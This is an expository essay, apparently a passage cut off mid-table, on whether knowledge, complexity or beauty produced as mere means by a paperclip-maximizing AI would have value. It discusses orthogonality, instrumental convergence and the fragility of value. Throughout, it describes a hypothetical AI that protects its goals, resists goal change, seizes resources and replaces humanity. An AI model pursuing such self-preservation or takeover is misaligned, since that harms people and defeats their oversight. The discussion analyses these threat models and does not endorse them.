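# Knowledge, beauty and complexity produced as means by an AI with alien goals: would they have value?

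## The question and the argument behind it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI risk mostly use it to illustrate how a machine could be highly intelligent and still indifferent to everything people care about. It also raises a question in the philosophy of value: would knowledge, beauty or achievement be worth anything in a world where nobody cared about them except as tools?

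Suppose the AI succeeds. Humans have died out, and it has filled several galaxies with paperclip factories. Production on that scale is difficult, so the AI has a complete theory of physics, takes stars apart for raw material and runs computations far larger than all human thought combined. A human might have found some of the machinery beautiful. Nobody but the AI is left to care about it, and the AI would scrap any of it if it found a more efficient way to make paperclips.

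In the blog post *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Arun suspects that a world devoted to making paperclips would be rich, with interplanetary missions, a vast amount of science and engineering, and perhaps play and art to keep the machines inventive. "A barren objective does not necessarily produce a barren world," Arun writes. Part of this richness would come from rogue machines that evolve away from the original goal and form communities. Those machines might come to care about what they make, so the value of their art poses no special puzzle. It is harder to say whether the physics and machinery produced by an AI that only ever cares about paperclips would add anything good to the world. One can ask this and still think that the death of humanity would be a catastrophe.

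### Goals, means and intelligence

An optimizer is a system that chooses the actions that best achieve its goal. It values something finally if it values it for its own sake, and instrumentally if it values it only as a means to something else. The paperclip AI values paperclips finally, and steel, rockets and physics instrumentally. Maximizing the number of paperclips is an alien goal, meaning a final goal that humans would not recognize as worth pursuing.

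In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI clever enough to finish physics could therefore still have a goal as pointless as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever, or making paperclips.

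The thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understood them would feel moved to act on them. An optimizer might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding takes. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. So someone who believes in objective value cannot simply assume that the AI would notice that knowledge is good and begin to value it.

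The same paper contains the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. This is the main reason to expect a paperclip maximizer to do any physics.

### Good for someone, and simply good

Philosophers apply the word "final" to goodness as well as to attitudes. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and this need not match how anyone regards it. A miser prizes coins for their own sake, although coins are worth having only for what they buy. The paperclip AI may be making the opposite mistake by treating knowledge of physics as only a means when it is valuable for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) distinguishes final value from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. If the two differ, a thing's origin or purpose might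 affect whether it is good for its own sake. A theorem proved to help make paperclips could then differ in value from the same theorem proved out of curiosity.

Philosophers also dispute whether anything can have final value without being good for someone. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* distinguishes what is good for a person, meaning that it benefits them, from what is good simpliciter, or without qualification. Things that are good simpliciter are impersonal goods, which make the world better without having to be good for anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Value Theory*, Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard each claim that nothing can be good without being good for someone. G. E. Moore, by contrast, struggled to make sense of "good for". If Kraut and Korsgaard are right, the physics in the paperclip future could have value only by benefiting the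 AI, and it is far from clear that the AI has a life that can go well or badly.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes anything good. Realists about value hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks or wants. Subjectivists hold that things are good only because of the attitudes of some valuer. The New World Encyclopedia's entry *Value, Philosophical theories of* links a rudimentary version of subjectivism to work by Perry from 1926. In this version, an object is good if and only if a person has a positive interest in it. The physics would then have at most a derivative goodness, since the AI is interested in it only as a means to paperclips. This version also has the awkward implication that the paperclips themselves are good, provided that the AI counts as a person.

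Perfectionism is the view that excellences such as knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, apart from pleasure or desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) covers several versions, and not all of them imply that the AI's science would have value. Human nature perfectionism, which goes back to Aristotle, ties the good to the development of human nature, which an AI doesn't have. Objective goods perfectionism starts from a list of goods that it doesn't derive from human nature, but it is still an account of what makes a human life excellent. Nonhumanistic perfectionism fits the paperclip case best, because it holds that great achievements in art and science can have value beyond any effect on human lives.

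Realism alone would not show that the paperclip future contains anything good. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) explains that a theory of value lists which states of affairs are intrinsically good and which are intrinsically evil. One theory can list pleasure as good, another knowledge and virtue. A realist can consistently hold that pleasure is the only good, and that it would be good whatever anybody thought about it. This realist would find nothing good in a galaxy of unfeeling factories. The case for value in the factories rests most naturally on perfectionist realism, the view that excellences are good whether or not anyone values them.

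### The fragility thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit reliably and in detail from human morals.

Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining minds that each lack one piece of human values, and he argues that any one of these omissions is enough to spoil the future. A mind that has every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one highly optimized experience and replay it forever. A mind that wants the feeling of discovery or of love, but does not care whether the feeling is accurate, would feel that it had made great discoveries without making any. A mind that cares about everything humans value except experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoys, although he was unsure whether such a mind is possible.

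He restated the idea more exactly in the reference page *Complexity of value* (2016). If an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes and an AI receives only 950 of them, it may produce 0% of the value instead of 95%. These figures are illustrative.

Both statements start from what an optimizer aims at, so a conclusion about what the future will contain requires some link between aims and results. Yudkowsky provides one in the 2009 essay, where he writes that valuable things appear "because a goal system that values them takes action to create them." He adds that a wonderful future, like paperclips, will not come from nowhere.

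This link would be broken by a byproduct good, which is something on a philosopher's list of final goods that an optimizer produces only as a means to, or side effect of, another goal. *Complexity of value* reproduces one such list, by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes truth, knowledge, understanding and beauty. If the AI's physics is knowledge in Frankena's sense, and if knowledge is good regardless of who has it and why, then the AI has produced something valuable that no goal system had as a final goal.

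The sentence supports the fragility thesis only if it is about final valuing. A defender of the link could answer that the AI does value its physics as a means, but a paperclip maximizer values an enormous number of things as means.

Some familiar judgements already cast doubt on the link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* mentions people who find intrinsic value in wildernesses untouched by humans, which presumably no goal system set out to make. Arun points to evolution, which has no aim beyond replication but led to science, friendship and music. Yudkowsky partly answers this. In his account, natural selection turned some means of reproduction into emotions that people have unconditionally, and people then created valuable things because they cared about them. An AI that treats physics only as a tool never takes that step. His answer does not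 cover the first creatures with such emotions, who came into being without anyone wanting them. He treats their appearance as a sort of moral miracle.

A counterexample to the link would not necessarily refute the fragility thesis, because "almost nothing" leaves room for a little value. To threaten the thesis, a good produced as a byproduct would have to be large as well as genuine.

### The opposing argument

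An informal version of the argument for byproduct goods appears in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, an online forum thread. The opening post asks readers to choose between a universe whose only mind is a paperclip-making AI and one with no life or intelligence at all. One commenter chose the AI because it would have to solve hard problems in physics and logistics, and would "achieve many triumphs I would like a descendant of humanity to achieve". Another thought it might do reasonably well on several theories, including perfectionism about scientific, technical and philosophical achievement. Others disagreed, and one saw no reason to care about a timeline with no minds in it to care. Many of the answers depended on whether the AI would prevent new life from evolving, which does not affect whether its physics would have value.

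In premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful optimizers with alien goals would produce a great deal of knowledge, complexity and computation, and perhaps beauty.
2. These products would be the real goods on the perfectionist's list and not look-alikes.
3. A thing can be good even if nobody values it for its own sake.
4. A thing can be good even if nobody experiences it.
5. The amount of value in these products would not be negligible.

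If all five are true, a future under an alien goal could contain a good deal of value, and the fragility thesis is false. That future might still not be good on balance. One participant in the thread thought the AI worse than nothing, partly because it might run simulations of its ancestors, and any suffering in those simulations would weigh against the value of the AI's physics.

Each premise has opponents. Yudkowsky argues that most optimizers would explore only as much as efficiency required and then repeat the best method they had found, so the output might be less varied than its admirers expect. The paperclip future might be interesting only during a short period of research at the start, before a very long period of manufacture.

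Whether the AI's products are the real goods depends on how one describes the goods. Frankena lists beauty and proportion "in objects contemplated", and he lists the experience of achievement rather than achievement itself. Factories that nobody contemplates would not qualify, however elegant they were. He lists knowledge without any such condition, which is one reason the AI's physics is a stronger example than its architecture.

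The premise about amount depends partly on how separate goods combine. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends a claim related to the fragility thesis. It argues that even a rich and free human future could lose most of its potential value through a single flaw, such as a mistaken view of wellbeing, and it suggests treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. If conscious experience is one of those factors, a future without it has zero value, however good its physics. If the factors are added instead, the physics keeps whatever value it has. The five premises fit much more easily with addition.

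### Which optimizers are in question

The argument also needs different premises depending on whether the optimizer is conscious and whether it values knowledge for its own sake. An unconscious machine can value knowledge in the thin sense used here, which requires only that the machine's goal refer to knowledge.

| | It values knowledge finally | It values knowledge only instrumentally |
|---|---|---|
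| The optimizer is conscious | A curious mind that enjoys finding things out | **In question.** Somebody experiences the physics, but nobody prizes it for its own sake |
| The optimizer is not conscious | A machine that seeks discoveries as its goal and feels nothing | **In question.** Nobody experiences the physics and nobody prizes it for its own sake |

The unconscious machine that seeks discoveries is close to the discoverer without experience in *Value is Fragile*. Bostrom's calculator of pi would also belong in the column for final valuing, if an endless string of digits counts as knowledge. The paperclip maximizer belongs in the other column, whether or not it is conscious. The argument needs both the premise about valuing and the premise about experience if the maximizer is unconscious, but it does not need the premise about experience if the maximizer is conscious and aware of its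 physics. Someone could therefore accept the experience requirement (that nothing is good unless it is, or is part of, something that somebody consciously experiences) and still find value in the physics of a conscious maximizer.

"Nobody values it", "nobody experiences it" and "it benefits nobody" are three different conditions. A conscious paperclip maximizer could experience its physics while valuing it only as a tool, and an unconscious machine could have knowledge as its final goal. Whether the physics benefits the AI depends on the theory of wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an objective list view, on which goods such as knowledge and friendship contribute to a person's wellbeing in their own right. If that view extends to AIs, a conscious maximizer might benefit from its physics without wanting it for its own sake. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, the paperclips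 would benefit the AI and the physics would only help to produce them. If it consists in having positive rather than negative experiences, as hedonism holds, neither would benefit the AI unless it felt something pleasant along the way.

These objections need different answers. Evidence that the physics benefits the AI would remove Kraut and Korsgaard's objection. A subjectivist could accept that evidence and still deny that the physics is good, arguing that nobody wants it for its own sake.

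## What a powerful optimizer would produce as a means

The argument's first premise is that powerful optimizers with alien goals would produce a great deal of knowledge, complexity and computation, and perhaps beauty. Nobody has yet seen such an optimizer at work on a large scale, so the case for this prediction rests mostly on reasoning about which means would help a machine reach its goal. It gives us much more reason to expect some kinds of knowledge than others, and very little reason to expect art.

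### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro was one of the first to argue that very different machines would behave in similar ways. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its builders designed it very carefully. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to study their own workings, improve themselves, clarify their goals, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

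The drive toward self-improvement leads fairly directly to knowledge. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns to learn faster, performs better for the rest of its existence. But changing its own code is also a serious risk, because a mistake could alter its goals and leave it working against its original ones. It would therefore want to understand itself in detail before changing anything. Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) also listed creativity as a drive, alongside efficiency, self-preservation and resource acquisition, but he did not mention it in the later talk.

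Bostrom listed five convergent means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and better informed, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Better technology would probably include von Neumann probes, spaceships that repair and copy themselves. One successful probe could start a wave of colonization that spread in all directions at a fraction of the speed of light. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from other stars to build defenses around the planet, or computers that worked out better plans for it. If Bostrom is right, the paperclip future would contain plenty of machinery and computation, but whether that amounts to valuable complexity depends partly on how one measures complexity.

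Bostrom was more cautious about knowledge, and saw no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge it cannot use. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need to know little itself. Learning takes time and effort, and memories take up storage. His example is the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a suitable rock. Even inconsistent beliefs can be harmless. A bookmaker can take money from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but an agent that never expects to meet one has little reason to correct its probabilities.

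Similar limits apply to technology. A superintelligence without rivals might leave an invention undeveloped because it had no use for it, or because the research would use more resources than the invention was likely to yield. It might also avoid technologies that threatened its own stability, just as a world government might avoid those that would help rebels. It would not face some of the pressures that drive human research, such as arms races.

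Bostrom thought an agent would have the most reason to enhance its own cognition if it had fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the accessible universe as it liked. The paperclip maximizer fits this description.

### When research pays

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of information by how much it improves decisions. Suppose that an agent can take various actions *a*, and that an experiment could have various results *r*. The expected value of the information is then:

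VOI = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ EU(a | r) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here P(r) is the probability of a result, EU(a | r) is the expected utility of an action once the agent knows the result, and "max" picks the best available action. The first term is the agent's expected utility if it runs the experiment and acts on what it finds, and the second is its expected utility if it acts straight away. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done without it. It is zero if no possible result would change what the agent does. Bostrom points out that the standard model makes idealizing assumptions, including that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind.

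The experiment also uses resources that the AI could turn into paperclips. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into one paperclip. A research project uses 5 units and might raise the yield. The remaining 95 units can be expected to produce more than 100 paperclips only if the expected gain in yield is more than 5/95, or about 5.3%. A project with a 20% chance of raising the yield by 50% has an expected gain of 10%, so the AI can expect 104.5 paperclips and should do the research. If the chance of success is only 2%, the expected gain is 1%, so the AI can expect 95.95 paperclips and should skip the research.

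If the AI instead has a million units, the project still uses only 5, so the expected gain only has to exceed 5/999,995, or about 0.0005%. The project with a 2% chance of success would now yield about 10,000 extra paperclips on average. Even a 1 in 50,000 chance of the same improvement would justify the project.

An optimizer with more resources would therefore do more research, since a discovery takes the same resources to make however many factories use it. But the share of its resources that goes into research could stay tiny. If 10,000 such projects were worth doing, they would take 5% of the AI's million units. If an AI with a billion units found 100,000 projects worth doing, it would do ten times as much research but use only 0.05% of its units. The numbers of projects are invented, but they show how a future could contain far more science than human history and still consist almost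 entirely of paperclips.

Some knowledge would be useless to the AI however many resources it had. For example, once it has taken the Earth apart, knowing the songs of extinct birds is unlikely to affect any decision about making paperclips. Pure mathematics is harder to rule out, because nobody can be sure in advance which theorems will be useful. Number theory had few practical uses before cryptographers applied it. An AI with enough resources to pursue research that had a 1 in 50,000 chance of being useful might do a lot of speculative mathematics.

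### Exploration and repetition

Research also takes time away from production. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration (trying something uncertain) and exploitation (using the best known method).

Suppose a factory makes 100 paperclips an hour. An untested design has a 10% chance of making 120 an hour and a 90% chance of making 80. An hour's trial produces 84 paperclips on average, 16 fewer than the current design. Afterwards the factory has a 10% chance of making 20 extra paperclips in every remaining hour, an average gain of 2 an hour. The trial therefore increases expected output if the factory will run for more than eight hours afterwards. An optimizer running the factory for a billion years should certainly try the new design, but it should do so early and then use whichever design is better.

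This pattern is why Yudkowsky expects most optimizers to end up repeating themselves. People, by contrast, get bored with things that still work, and much of the variety in human life comes from that. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to tire of a good factory. It could also run a trial in one factory and send the result to a million others, so exploration might be a very small part of its activity even at the start.

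One reply is that an efficient search need not stop. As the AI's resources grow, smaller and smaller improvements become worth finding. Its circumstances would also change. A design that works best near one star may do badly near another, and stars age. Bostrom thought that an optimizer might keep refining its plans and defenses indefinitely, despite steeply diminishing returns, because extra resources would take less and less effort to obtain.

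He gave an example of what such endless inquiry might involve. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips makes them, then uses its spare resources to count them again and again, because each check makes success very slightly more certain. A perfectionist is unlikely to regard these repeated counts as discoveries, even though the AI never stops investigating. The maximizer's research would be more varied than this for as long as there was useful physics left to find, but nobody knows how long that would be.

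### Keeping and erasing what it has learned

A perfectionist may also care how long the knowledge lasts. An optimizer would keep a result as long as it expected the result to save more resources than storing it used. A good factory design would be worth copying into every probe. The reasoning behind the design and the record of failed experiments would help only if the AI might need to revise the design or adapt it to new conditions. Omohundro described a case in which a system might delete even parts of its own goal that it did not expect to need, if the full description took up a lot of storage.

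For most of the AI's existence, these pressures would be weak. A complete library of physics would be tiny compared with a galaxy's worth of factories, and rediscovering physics after an accident would take far more resources than keeping spare copies. The pressures would grow near the end, when the AI had used up the other matter within reach and its memory banks were some of the last raw material. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible at some final moment would have a reason to turn the library into paperclips too. If it also had to protect the paperclips from decay, it would keep whatever it needed for repairs.

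Human knowledge would probably fare worse. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a paperclip maximizer that erases all records of human history to make paperclips from their atoms.

### Physics, music and beauty

In the same post, Alexander distinguishes things that come with any goal from things that may be accidents of how human minds work. He puts physics in the first group: "Even a paperclip maximizer will want to study physics," if only to build better machines. He is less sure about art. If people make art mostly to signal something about themselves, an AI that is not one individual among many might have no use for it. He suspects music is a spandrel, a biologist's term for a feature that arises as a side effect of other features. An AI ruthlessly optimized for one goal might lose all such things.

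Alexander makes these suggestions briefly and does not defend any particular account of where art and music come from. The point about signaling is also strongest for an AI without rivals. Optimizers that had to bargain with each other might want to display their strength or prove that they could keep a promise. Bostrom thought that an agent might adopt a new final goal of honoring its commitments so that others would trust it. Some of these displays might be elaborate, but optimizers would have no reason to make them artistic if something plainer worked as well.

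Beautiful machinery is a more plausible byproduct than music. People often admire efficient structures such as suspension bridges, whose shape depends largely on the loads they carry. But efficiency need not produce anything a human would admire. Alexander's maximizer, for example, has no recognizable factories, since it exists mainly as a rapidly expanding cloud of microscopic robots.

The machine-learning researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber offered a more hopeful view of the link between intelligence and beauty. In his theory of compression progress, an observer finds something beautiful, roughly, when the observer can describe it briefly in familiar terms. For example, one can describe a symmetrical face by describing the left side and adding that the right side is its mirror image. Something is interesting while the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly, and progress is the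 amount of information saved by the shorter description. A physicist who finds one law behind a thousand measurements makes the same general kind of progress as a listener who begins to hear the structure in an unfamiliar piece of music.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss Schmidhuber's ideas in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their account, he proposed that superintelligent AIs should have one overriding goal, to find simple explanations for everything they observe. He argued that such AIs would appreciate science and art, and would protect humans because humans produce both.

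They reply that the AI could get simple explanations with far less effort. A pseudo-random number generator turns a short starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. An AI that does not know the seed has to record a million digits one by one. If a device then reveals the seed, the AI can replace the record with a short number and a rule. It could surround itself with such devices and find simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster than by talking to people, and it would not need art.

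A defender of Schmidhuber could say that progress should count only if the AI learns a pattern it can use elsewhere, which would exclude learning a seed, since one seed reveals nothing about the next. But this changes the goal, and somebody would then have to look for easy ways to satisfy the new one.

Schmidhuber's AI would value something close to beauty for its own sake, so any art it made would not be a clear case of a byproduct good. But if a machine that seeks simple patterns could do without art, a paperclip maximizer has even less reason to make it. Schmidhuber's theory gives more reason to expect beauty in the maximizer's physics. Compact laws are easier to calculate with, so an optimizer has a practical reason to look for them, and many physicists find such laws beautiful.

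Yudkowsky and Soares think people who expect an AI to produce art often consider only the solutions a human would like. They compare this with an episode in biology. Some early-20th-century biologists wondered why foxes had not evolved to eat fewer rabbits and so avoid famine. In the 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favored groups that kept their numbers down. None of the beetles learned to eat less. Some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some came to prefer eating larvae. The experiment is weak evidence of how an intelligent planner would behave, but it is a good reason not to assume that an efficient solution will be attractive.

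### Philosophical doubts about convergence

Most philosophers who criticize instrumental convergence are worried about its role in arguments that AI will be catastrophic, but their criticisms also apply to the prediction that alien optimizers would do science.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), distinguishes between what would be useful for an agent to have and what would be rational for it to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, a finished theory of physics would be useful to almost any optimizer that wants to build things, but the optimizer still has to decide whether finding it is worth the time and resources.

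Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that such an agent would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that allow more choices later, and, in many cases, choices that preserve its desires. He finds no general bias toward cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. The tendency to leave less to chance might even count against cognitive enhancement, since an agent may not be able to predict what it will do once it is smarter.

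His result limits how many alien goals would lead to science. A random desire might be for something that physics barely helps with, such as dancing the Macarena. Gallow also gives the example of an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, which research would only delay. The paperclip maximizer, however, has a specified goal rather than a random one, and it can always use more matter, more energy and a better way of turning them into paperclips. The premise is much more plausible for goals like this than for alien goals in general.

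Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing agents would pursue some power does not show that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without wanting to obliterate every competitor. The premise about knowledge also concerns degree, since it predicts a great deal of knowledge. But an AI that cares only about paperclips has no competing values to hold it back, so Thorstad's argument casts more doubt on whether such an AI will exist than on how much research it would do.

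Omohundro and Bostrom expected a paperclip-making AI to protect its goal, since a future self with other goals would make fewer paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require this, because an agent that has abandoned a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it still has. If they are right, an optimizer could come to care about physics for its own sake, or adopt a goal that needs no physics, without being irrational. In the first case, its physics would no longer be only a means to paperclips.

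The argument that an agent with unknown goals would seek knowledge is stronger than the argument for most other convergent means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent's options as the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Free information never removes these options, because the agent can ignore the information. An agent with unknown goals is therefore at least as likely to accept free information as to refuse it. Tarsney admits that real information is almost never free. When a choice involves giving something up, knowing that an agent is rational may not be enough to predict what it will choose.

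Even free information can be bad for an agent whose choices others can predict. In another of Gallow's examples, an AI that wants only paperclips will soon choose whether to hand over one paperclip. An infallible predictor has analyzed its program and gave it 100 paperclips in advance if they predicted that it would hand one over. On one standard account of rational choice, the AI will hand over the paperclip if it doesn't know the prediction, because doing so is a sign that it received the 100. If it knows the prediction, it will keep the paperclip, which means that it will have received nothing in advance. If the AI can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, doing so leaves it with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips, while learning the prediction leaves it with none. An AI that could bind itself in advance to handing over the paperclip would not need to give up the 90.

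Cases like this depend on a very accurate predictor, which a maximizer with no rivals would rarely meet. But they suggest that the maximizer might need some philosophy, since its view of rational choice would affect how many paperclips it got.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. He finds that neither accounts based on probability nor accounts based on fit support the claim that AIs with almost any goal would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. He also describes a more optimistic convergence claim, held by some philosophers, that believing what the evidence supports helps an agent achieve almost any goal. That would give most optimizers a reason to have accurate beliefs about whatever matters to their plans, but not necessarily to gather more evidence.

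The prediction that an optimizer would acquire knowledge is safest when it has few rivals, a long future and a goal that can always absorb more resources. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An AI that has filled several galaxies with factories clearly belongs to the first group. It would probably have learned a great deal of physics and engineering along the way, though perhaps no more than it could use.

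## Whether a means that every agent wants is good in itself

If almost every intelligent agent would want knowledge as a means, perhaps that makes knowledge good in itself. This would be the most direct argument from instrumental convergence to the conclusion that the paperclip AI's physics has value. It does not rely on a human philosopher's list of goods, so it seems to avoid the objection that people admire alien science only because it matches their own tastes.

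### From useful to good

In 2008, a blogger known as Roko suggested that people should adopt what he called universal instrumental values as their final goals. He meant things that almost any agent would do or seek as a means, such as creativity. Roko thought a morality built on them would be more objective than Yudkowsky's.

Richard Hollerith, who posted as richard hollerith2, had been developing a similar idea for longer. An agent with his "goal system zero" would act roughly like the paperclip AI without the goal of making paperclips. It would aim to make the process that pursues its goals more secure and robust, which would probably involve vast computations and machines leaving Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. It would also aim to improve its model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology.

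A critic objected that almost every agent has an instrumental reason to avoid being converted to goal system zero. Hollerith replied that the same is true of almost every other goal system, including the one Yudkowsky hoped to give an AI. This is a fair defense, since resistance from agents with other goals doesn't make a goal worse. But the objection is a problem for anyone who thinks that convergence makes things good, because keeping one's final goals unchanged is on Bostrom's list of convergent means. If everything on the list is good in itself, then it is good in itself for a paperclip maximizer to keep caring only about paperclips.

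Tim Tyler, who often commented on these proposals, thought both were much the same idea as Omohundro's drives. He also linked them to "God's utility function", a phrase from the biologist Richard Dawkins. In 1995, Dawkins asked what an engineer who had designed living things would have been trying to maximize. He answered that it was the survival of DNA, but Tyler argued in *God's Utility Function* that it was the production of entropy, or roughly, disorder. Living things take in concentrated energy, use it to grow and reproduce, and give off waste heat. Tyler argued that natural selection favors whatever uses up the available energy first and best, and he saw fusion reactors as a continuation of what rainforests do.

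In his essay, Tyler describes what nature tends to do. He does not claim that entropy is good, which would be a strange theory of value. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than the living forest did, but hardly anyone would call the fire an improvement for that reason.

The philosopher Nick Land made the most ambitious claim, that the convergent drives are the only ends an intelligence needs. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, retells and defends his view. In this view, nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Means "harden into ends" under selection pressure, and the highest of these ends is intelligence, because it improves every other means.

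Land also argued that an advanced intelligence has to work on its own thinking, and he found it laughable that its basic motive could come from anywhere else. One reader of the 2026 essay could not see why wanting to think better would prevent a mind from wanting other things too. Land's argument seems to need an extra step, because a paperclip maximizer could constantly work on its own thinking only to make more paperclips.

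### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in the blog post *Invisible Frameworks*, and his simplest objection was that no action is universal. There is a possible mind whose only goal is not to press a green button, whatever the button does. One could instead consider what a large majority of possible minds would do, but there are infinitely many, so one would need a way to weight them. One would also need a way to sort actions into kinds, because most agents might choose "doing physics" but not "doing physics that has no foreseeable use".

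Yudkowsky allowed that, under some weighting of possible minds, most would probably press certain buttons, such as one that gave them free energy. But the things most minds want might not include what a perfectionist values. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow found no general bias toward becoming smarter or improving technology.

A further objection is that a means gets its worth from its end. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes someone who is about to drive to a supermarket for chocolate when they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. There is now no point in driving, and so no point in getting into the car.

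Roko's proposal would give the driver a reason to set off anyway, because almost every agent finds travel useful. Yudkowsky called this double-counting. Suppose the chocolate is worth 10 to the driver and the fuel costs 2, so the trip is worth 8. If the driver also values driving in itself, at the 10 it usually brings, the trip seems to be worth 18. After the earthquake the trip is worth −2, but the driver values it at 8 and goes.

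Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had thought of creativity, and not of driving around without a destination, because creativity already appealed to him. Another reader argued that destroying every agent with different goals also looks useful for almost any goal, yet nobody proposed making it a final value. Tyler answered that agents usually have better things to do, because fighting everyone else takes so many resources. That may be true of animals and people, but it is less reassuring about an AI that could destroy its rivals with few resources, and in the paperclip story humans have already died out.

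The objection about borrowed worth shows that being useful does not make a thing good in itself, but a useful thing could still be good in itself for some other reason. Health is useful for almost everything, and many people think it is also worth having for its own sake. The AI's physics could likewise be both a means to paperclips and good in itself.

Yudkowsky's deepest objection was to Roko's standard, which treated the fact that most agents do something as a means as a reason to want it for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer could agree that most agents travel and still see no reason to value travel. Yudkowsky compared Roko to the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. Showing them that 91 is 13 times 7 gives them a decisive reason to reject a heap of 91. The arithmetic is objective, but it moves only a mind that already cares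 about primes. Similarly, how many agents want something may be objective, given a fixed weighting, but someone still has to care about the answer. Yudkowsky added that the amount of health in a region can be just as objective once health is precisely defined, so objectivity doesn't set Roko's standard apart.

Roko at first rejected Yudkowsky's test for an objective moral theory as too strict. As Roko read it, every possible computer program would have to agree with the theory, and no theory could pass because one can write a program that always answers "I disagree". He thought that facts about reality might still single out some values as special. After long thought, he accepted that finding universality compelling is itself a preference that a person can reject. He still thought he might be able to rescue the idea of a standard set of values, but he was no longer sure anyone should care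 about it.

Roko may have conceded more than he needed to. Realists about value don't usually think that a moral truth must persuade every mind, just as a broken calculator doesn't disprove arithmetic. A realist could therefore say that universal means are good in themselves and that the maximizer fails to appreciate this. But the realist would then be claiming that usefulness to most agents makes a thing good for its own sake, and the chocolate example gives us strong reason to doubt that. Many agents do pursue the same means, but this isn't evidence for the claim, because they pursue them for the sake of other things.

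### What agents with opposite goals agree on

Carl Shulman, a researcher who often wrote about AI risk, raised a different problem in an exchange that Roko later quoted. Suppose one agent wants as much suffering as possible and another wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants power, knowledge and resources for itself and for agents who share its goal, but not for the other. Each might prefer everyone to be less capable if that would help its own side.

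Roko answered that he had been thinking of each agent in isolation. Agents considered that way will all draw up much the same list of things to do, but this is a much weaker kind of agreement than his argument needs. Two people who both want the last seat on a bus have the same desire in one sense, but they cannot both get what they want. An impersonal good is supposed to make the world better, and the fact that every agent wants power for itself does not identify any state of the world that they all want.

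LessWrong readers returned to the problem in a rerun thread for the old post *Invisible Frameworks*. One of them, who wanted to maximize happiness, imagined a button that would give his future self free energy. He would press it because he would use the energy to make people happy. An agent that wanted to minimize happiness would refuse to press the same button. Another reader replied with an example in which the positions of two switches determine how much happiness there will be.

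| | Switch B left alone | Switch B flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Switch A left alone | +1 | −1 |
| Switch A flipped | +3 | −3 |

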